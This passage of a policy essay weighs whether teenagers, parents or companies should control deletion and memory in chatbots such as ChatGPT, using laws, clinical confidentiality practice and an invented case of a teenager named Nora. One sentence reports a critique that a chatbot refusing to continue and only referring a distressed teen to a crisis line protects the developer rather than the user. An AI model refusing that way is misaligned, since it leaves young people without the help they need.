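Adam's Law comes closest to resolving the conflict. It exempts safety information from its memory limits, and it also requires companies to preserve some evidence. Once a company has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows from the chats that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must keep any conversation that indicates self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, and it can't delete the account during that time. The California Consumer Privacy Act already lets companies refuse to delete data that another law requires them to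 keep, so the teenager probably couldn't have those chats erased. An earlier draft, as described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defined an "ephemeral mode" that would have permanently deleted conversations within 48 hours, but the signed law doesn't include it.

However, the duty to preserve depends on how the company responds. If it offers to connect the teenager to a helpline and doesn't notify a parent, the duty apparently begins only if the company learns of serious self-harm or a death. Companies that send alerts therefore take on the extra work of storing the evidence, which gives them a reason not to send alerts.

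For children under 13, a parent's order to delete under COPPA would probably prevail over Adam's Law, which doesn't require anything that violates federal law. In the EU, a company can refuse erasure if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims. The GDPR has no general exception for old chats that might later help someone notice a danger.

The CHATBOT Act could erase the most records at once. When it took effect, companies would have to close the account of any user they knew to be a teenager whose parent hadn't consented, and immediately delete the teenager's personal data. The family would have 90 days to request a copy, though the bill doesn't explain how a company could supply data it had already deleted. The bill makes no exception for accounts with recent signs of suicidal thoughts.

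Even Adam's Law protects only conversations that already indicate self-harm. It would not require a company to keep any of Sam's three requests, or to compare them before they were deleted.

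## Who should control a reset: teenager, parent or company

Control over resets in ChatGPT is already divided. A linked parent decides whether memory is on, the teenager can probably delete chats, and OpenAI may use some earlier context for safety regardless of their choices. The laws that take effect in 2027 settle only parts of this, so companies and legislators still have to decide whether this division is right. The right division may differ by type of reset, because a family can turn memory back on but can't recover a deleted chat.

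### The case for the teenager

Doctors have argued about teenagers' secrets for much longer than technology companies have. *How to approach and take care of minor adolescents* (Michaud, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023), a position paper of the European Academy of Paediatrics, describes a 15-year-old called Maria who fears she is pregnant. Her strict parents don't know about her 18-year-old boyfriend. The school nurse's test is negative, and Maria asks her to tell nobody. According to the paper, the nurse can agree if she is confident that Maria understands her situation and will take better care of herself. The nurse should still encourage Maria to talk to her parents, and would have to break the promise if someone's life were in danger or Maria were being abused.

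Keeping such promises has a practical benefit. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Preserving confidentiality*, teenagers who trust a clinic to keep their information confidential are more likely to seek care, talk about sensitive subjects and come back. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) adds that some groups, including teenagers in foster care and LGBTQIA+ teenagers, may worry about confidentiality more than most. Nobody has shown the same effect for chatbots, but a teenager who knows she can't erase what she types has a similar reason to hold back.

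A teenager can't know what a chatbot will do with the things she tells it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) argues that free conversation encourages people to disclose sensitive things, and that it is hard for them to foresee at the time how a disclosure will be used or what risks it will carry. A boy who writes at 13 that he might be gay may not want ChatGPT to allude to it at 15, while a friend is looking at the screen.

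Some teenagers need to be able to erase a chat to stay physically safe. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the main treaty on children's rights, warns that privacy may be vital when parents threaten a child's safety or are fighting over the child's care. If a girl asks ChatGPT whether something her stepfather does is normal, she may need to delete the chat before he picks up her phone.

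A reset can also help a user end an unhealthy attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers, though the posters' ages could not be verified. It recommends giving users clear ways to delete memories, start afresh or leave without guilt. Some of the users it quotes wanted the opposite. One copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, and a teenager could undo a parent's reset in much the same way. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes how users can export their data and mentions no age limit.

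Teenagers who control deletion may use it at the worst moment, as when a boy writes something frightening at two in the morning and deletes it ten minutes later, while still upset. Michaud and colleagues cite research in which many adolescents decide as maturely as adults when calm, but less maturely when upset or under pressure from friends.

A waiting period would give a teenager time to change his mind about deleting a chat. OpenAI already takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, but doesn't let anyone restore it during that time. If the teenager alone could restore it for the first two weeks, he could still hide it from his parents immediately. ChatGPT also has locked chats, which keep a conversation without letting its new messages personalise ordinary chats. OpenAI doesn't say whether teenagers can use locked chats, but if they can, some might not need to delete anything.

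The objection is much weaker when the teenager only wants to turn memory off, because that deletes no chats. It is hard to see why a 15-year-old with a linked account should need her mother's permission to turn memory off if she dislikes being remembered.

### The case for the parent

A parent knows things that no company does. If a boy stops sleeping in May, his father may know that this happens before every exam, or that the boy's grandfather died in April. The father can also take him to a doctor. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* explains that when researchers judge a minor to be at imminent risk, they usually contact the parents first. One team it cites doesn't reassess the teenager before calling, partly because reassessment had rarely changed the decision.

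A parent can know a child well without knowing what a chatbot means to the child. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts in Reddit communities for parents and for teenagers. Emotional support or companionship came up as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'. People choose to post on Reddit, so these figures don't describe all families. Still, they fit with *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a nationally representative survey from 2025 that also covered young adults. About 8 million young Americans had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and about 5 million of those had told no one. A parent who turns memory off may therefore be unknowingly taking away something their child relies on.

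A mother who turns off a chatbot's memory could ask her daughter first, and she can turn it back on if that was a mistake. Parents need complete or nearly complete knowledge before they permanently delete a record, but not before they make a decision they can reverse. If parents could delete a teenager's chats, an abusive parent could delete a girl's questions about her stepfather, which may be the only account of what he did.

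Some of the strongest arguments for parental control only support telling parents about danger. Larry Magid, who runs the online-safety group ConnectSafely, supported self-harm alerts in a statement that Meta published with its own announcement, but he also said he believes teenagers have a right to privacy. A parent can receive such an alert without having any control over the chat history that triggered it.

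Strict parental control has a drawback even in loving families. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research in which relying too heavily on restrictions made it harder for children to learn to regulate themselves. A 17-year-old who has never decided what a chatbot may remember will have to make that decision alone at 18.

### The case for the company

Only the company can read across chats. A parent sees the teenager at home and the chatbot may have only one request to go on, but a company such as OpenAI has the whole record. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, the ways teenagers typically talk about suicide include hinting at it and revealing things gradually. If most young people who confide in a chatbot tell nobody else, the company may be the only one able to notice.

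OpenAI has made this argument about hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that risks often emerge across several interactions. She gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Sam's requests have the same structure, but a hacker is trying to harm someone else, while a teenager who asks for privacy may just want privacy.

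The company also earns money from the relationship it would be supervising. One user quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues kept renewing a paid plan because losing access to the chatbot felt unbearable. A company with full control over resets would have a financial reason to make them difficult. It may also have a legal reason to make them easy, since old chats can become evidence against it, as they did in the Raines' case.

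Even a well-meaning company may protect itself before it helps the teenager. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that a chatbot that detects distress, refuses to continue and refers the user to a crisis line may protect the developer but fail to meet a young person's immediate needs. The company can also be wrong, and the late and missing alerts in outside tests give little reason to trust its judgment unchecked.

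The best answer is to split control, so that the company could handle detecting danger, which it is good at, while the family decides what the chatbot remembers. The company profits when a chatbot remembers a teenager's tastes and troubles, but it doesn't need those memories to detect danger. OpenAI seems willing to accept a similar arrangement, because it endorsed Adam's Law, according to the Los Angeles Times, and that law exempts safety information from its limits on memory.

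### Age limits, joint consent and no memory at all

The simplest way to share control is by age. Parents could decide everything for children under 13 and only whether to turn memory on for those aged 13 to 15. Teenagers could take over at 16. Michaud and colleagues distrust fixed ages like these because teenagers mature at different speeds, and the same teenager may be ready for one decision but not another. To show how much decisions can differ, they contrast checking whether one's vaccinations are up to date with having an abortion.

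A nurse can meet Maria several times before deciding what she can handle, but OpenAI can't do that with millions of teenagers, so it needs some rule. A rule based on age is at least easy to state, but it could also depend on the decision. A 13-year-old could be allowed to turn memory off, which is safe and reversible, even if she needs a parent to turn it on.

Joint consent would work well for chatbot memory. Memory would stay off until the parent and the teenager had both agreed to it, and either could turn it off again. A 16-year-old who finds memory creepy could refuse it, and families would have to discuss it, which many haven't done. For a teenager without a linked parent, memory would presumably stay off until some set age.

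Requiring joint consent for deletion would be dangerous because it would give parents a veto, which would be strongest in the homes where teenagers most need to act alone. A girl who had asked a chatbot about her stepfather, for example, would need a parent's approval to erase the question, and asking for it would reveal that there was something to erase.

A ban on memory for minors would avoid the argument over who should control it. It would also stop ordinary memory from making replies more flattering or less careful, as it did in several experiments. But *What should AI forget?* points out that switching memory off also prevents personalisation based on information people want the system to keep. And a ban on memory between chats wouldn't prevent attachment from developing within one very long chat.

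Keeping memory off by default and turning it on by agreement would give most of the protection of a ban with fewer drawbacks. If a ban also covered the company's safety system, it could hide a slow decline like the one in the next example.

### Four chats over three weeks

Nora, an invented 15-year-old, has a ChatGPT account linked to her mother's. On 4 May she asks for help with a history essay and mentions that she has been awake since four again. On 11 May she asks for a polite excuse to miss a friend's birthday and adds that nobody would notice either way. On 18 May she asks whether people can just stop liking music, because she hasn't touched her guitar in weeks. On 25 May she asks for an email to a teacher about next year's subjects and says she can't see why it matters what she picks.

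Each remark is mild, but together they describe poor sleep, withdrawal, loss of interest and hopelessness. A family doctor who heard all four would ask about depression, though they could also come from a tired girl who has quarrelled with her friends.

The table shows the situation during the fourth chat. Unless otherwise noted in a row, memory is on and the accounts are linked. Any change or deletion happens on 20 May. "Documented" means OpenAI describes the situation, "inferred" means it probably follows from what OpenAI describes, and "unknown" means OpenAI doesn't say.

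| What happens | What the model can use | What the company's detector can know | What ChatGPT tells the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Memory stays on | Documented: what it remembers from the earlier chats, though not every detail | Unknown: whether it compares the four chats, which OpenAI still stores | Inferred: nothing, since no remark seems serious enough for an alert |
| (b) Nora's mother turns memory off | Documented: the current chat and any safety context, but no personal memories | Unknown: whether it compares the chats, which OpenAI still stores | Inferred: nothing |
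| (c) Nora deletes the first three chats | Documented: any saved memories made from them, which may remain | Unknown: whether it can use chats awaiting erasure, or a safety summary based on them | Inferred: nothing, not even that she deleted them |
| (d) Nora uses unpersonalised temporary chats for all four | Documented: the current chat, with no memories of the other three | Unknown: whether it compares the copies that OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days | Inferred: nothing |
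| (e) Nora unlinks the accounts | Inferred: the same as in (a), if memory stays on | Unknown: whether it compares the chats, though it no longer has a parent to alert | Documented: that she unlinked them, but no safety alerts after that |

Every entry in the detector's column is unknown, although that column matters most for noticing a pattern. Nora's mother learns almost nothing in any row. ChatGPT would notify her only that Nora had unlinked the accounts, and after that it couldn't notify her of anything else.

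Memory may not help much even when it is on, since ChatGPT might remember the guitar but not the insomnia.

Suppose Nora had ended the fourth chat by writing that she would rather not be here any more. The detector would have had an explicit statement to flag in every row, and the flag could have led to an alert in all but the last. The earlier chats would then matter to the reviewer. In (a) and (b) they would still be in her account. If she had deleted them on 20 May, OpenAI should have erased them by 19 June. It should have erased any copy of her first temporary chat by 3 June.

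It isn't obvious that a company should alert parents to milder signs of distress. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports a study in which parents and experts in youth work read extracts from chatbot conversations and said when a company should involve parents. The experts wouldn't have told parents about ordinary sadness or loneliness. One would have offered a helpline after a fleeting mention of self-harm and told the parents only if it became a pattern. But many of the parents wanted to hear about a child's vulnerabilities well before a crisis.

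Professionals also disagree about the threshold. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* asked experts what researchers should tell the parents of a 16-year-old who had joined a study of risky behaviour. Their answers ranged from the study's overall results to nothing. By the standard of the experts on AI companions, Nora's mother should hear nothing yet. ChatGPT asking how she has been would probably help Nora most, but it has good reason to ask only if something connects the four chats.

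### Splitting the powers

One proposal would give each party control of the part of the record it has the best claim to. The family would control memory for personalisation, and the teenager could delete chats. A safety record containing only short notes on serious warning signs would survive either kind of reset for a fixed time. The company could use this record only to make replies safer and to help decide whether to alert someone.

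Hospitals already do something similar with teenagers' medical charts. *The Hospitalized Adolescent* (Breuner, Alderman and Jewell, 2023), a policy statement of the American Academy of Pediatrics, recommends that doctors record confidential discussions in a clearly marked part of the chart that parents can't open. Confidentiality has few exceptions, one of which is a risk of harm to the patient or others. So a record can be closed to parents and still help someone act in an emergency. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because a patient has usually met the people who write in her chart, and they are there to treat her.

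OpenAI has built part of this with its safety summaries, but it doesn't say whether they survive the deletion of a chat.

Nora's case shows the main difficulty with the proposal. The summaries OpenAI describes concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and she has mentioned none of these. If the record stays that narrow, deleting her first three chats erases the pattern. If it is broad enough to include sleeplessness and a neglected guitar, OpenAI would be tracking the moods of millions of teenagers, most of whom are fine, after they had asked for that information to be deleted.

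A narrow record would be better, even though it would miss some cases like Nora's. While she keeps her chats, the company's detector could compare them without writing any lasting note about her mood. When she deletes them, the company should keep only signs that would individually worry a trained reader. Losing her pattern is a real drawback. But if the company kept every sad remark after it was deleted, the delete button would do very little, and teenagers would find that out.

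Even for this narrow version, New York would probably have to add a safety exception to its new law.

### What a safety record would need

Teenagers would have to know about any notes the company keeps for safety. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that digital surveillance of children shouldn't take place without their knowledge. OpenAI describes its safety uses of context on its help pages, but few 14-year-olds read those. Common Sense Media lists five introductory screens in ChatGPT for Teens. The wellbeing screen, as the group quotes it, says that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics but doesn't mention keeping notes on them.

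The company could explain the record when a teenager opens an account and again when they press delete, with a sentence such as "We may keep a short safety note for 90 days." A notice after each worrying message would be more exact, but it could feel like a reprimand to someone who has just admitted something painful. Any notice may make some teenagers more guarded, but discovering a record nobody had told them about would probably make them even more so.

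The record also needs an expiry date that teenagers can check. If a boy writes that he has thought about killing himself, deletes the chat, and asks an ambiguous question about medicines 70 days later, a 30-day record will have expired but a 90-day record will still exist. No published evidence shows that 90 days is the right length, but it covers roughly a school term, which is at least a reason to start there.

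Each note should expire on its own schedule. If every new note extended the older ones, a girl with recurring low moods could have everything she wrote at 14 kept until she turned 18. On separate schedules, notes from a bad week in spring would expire by the end of summer, even if she had another bad week in June.

Some of the chatbot's notes will be wrong, and the committee says that children and their parents should be able to correct inaccurate data. A teenager has to see the notes to correct them, which is a good argument for showing them to her. Breuner and colleagues take a similar view of medical information, which they discourage doctors from withholding from competent adolescents in nearly all circumstances.

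If the company lets a teenager see its notes about her, it should ask for her password first and avoid graphic detail, because a parent holding her phone could open the page. She might also try to remove a note that is true. Instead of letting her delete it, the company could attach her explanation immediately ("this was for a short story") and have a trained reviewer decide whether the note should stay. The parents' right to correct data should probably give way here, since they would have to read the notes to use it.

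The company would also need someone other than a parent to contact. When telling parents could make things worse, Michaud and colleagues suggest involving another trusted adult, and *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* suggests the teenager's therapist, doctor or a local clinic. A teenager could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when she links her account, much as adults can with OpenAI's Trusted Contact. An abusive parent might find out and object, so the company shouldn't show the parent whom she named.

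These controls are of little use if outsiders can't check the company's claims about them. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* criticises current rules for companion chatbots because they don't require evidence that a system can recognise warning signs. It argues that companies should show that their systems recognise these signs consistently, in repeated tests and after major updates.

An auditor of the safety record would need to check both that notes are created when they should be and that they are deleted on time. She could set up accounts for fictional teenagers, send messages that should produce notes, delete the chats, and see whether the notes disappear on the promised day. If she followed 300 notes and all of them disappeared on time, she could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. She would also need the company's records of how many real teenagers have notes,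 how many notes reviewers withdrew as mistaken, and which staff had opened any notes.

### The charge of hidden surveillance

Critics could fairly describe this record as surveillance that continues after the user tries to stop it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI systems, distinguishes memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden. OpenAI's safety summaries seem to be the hidden kind. A teenager who picks an unpersonalised temporary chat could reasonably but wrongly believe that ChatGPT has no information about her.

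Telling teenagers about the notes and letting them read them would end the secrecy but not the surveillance. The committee says surveillance of children shouldn't be routine or indiscriminate, and software that checks every message is routine almost by definition. The committee also says surveillance should use the least intrusive means available and that there should be a right to object.

A defender can answer that the company already runs this software, and that a few expiring notes are less intrusive than keeping every chat in case it matters. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes automated systems that return limited safety signals without exposing prompts or responses to its staff. A similar design could produce a teenager's notes without a person reading her chats. Alerts to parents would still need human review, which is the main protection against false alarms.

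The right to object is harder to satisfy. If any teenager can opt out of the record, those in the most danger may be the first to do so, but if none can, the company is monitoring children who have told it to stop. The committee accepts that an organisation may override an objection when it can demonstrate legitimate, overriding grounds. Preventing a suicide is surely such a ground, but noticing that a girl has lost interest in music is not, so the committee's test favours a narrow record.

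If a record is made for safety, people may also want it for other purposes. A school might ask for it after a threat, or a father might demand it in a custody case to show that his daughter is unhappy at her mother's home. The company might want to know which users are lonely. The committee says that data gathered for a defined purpose should be used only for that purpose, and that countries should ban commercial profiling of children. A company's promise can't bind a court, so a law would have to protect the record from most of these requests. Deleting the record after a set period would also help, because nobody could obtain it after that.

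Some teenagers will leave the platform anyway. One expert interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* thought that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged all their conversations for parents. The proposed record is much smaller and closed to parents, but a worried 15-year-old may not understand the difference. The company would have to explain it to teenagers before they have anything to hide, and then refuse parents who ask to see the record.
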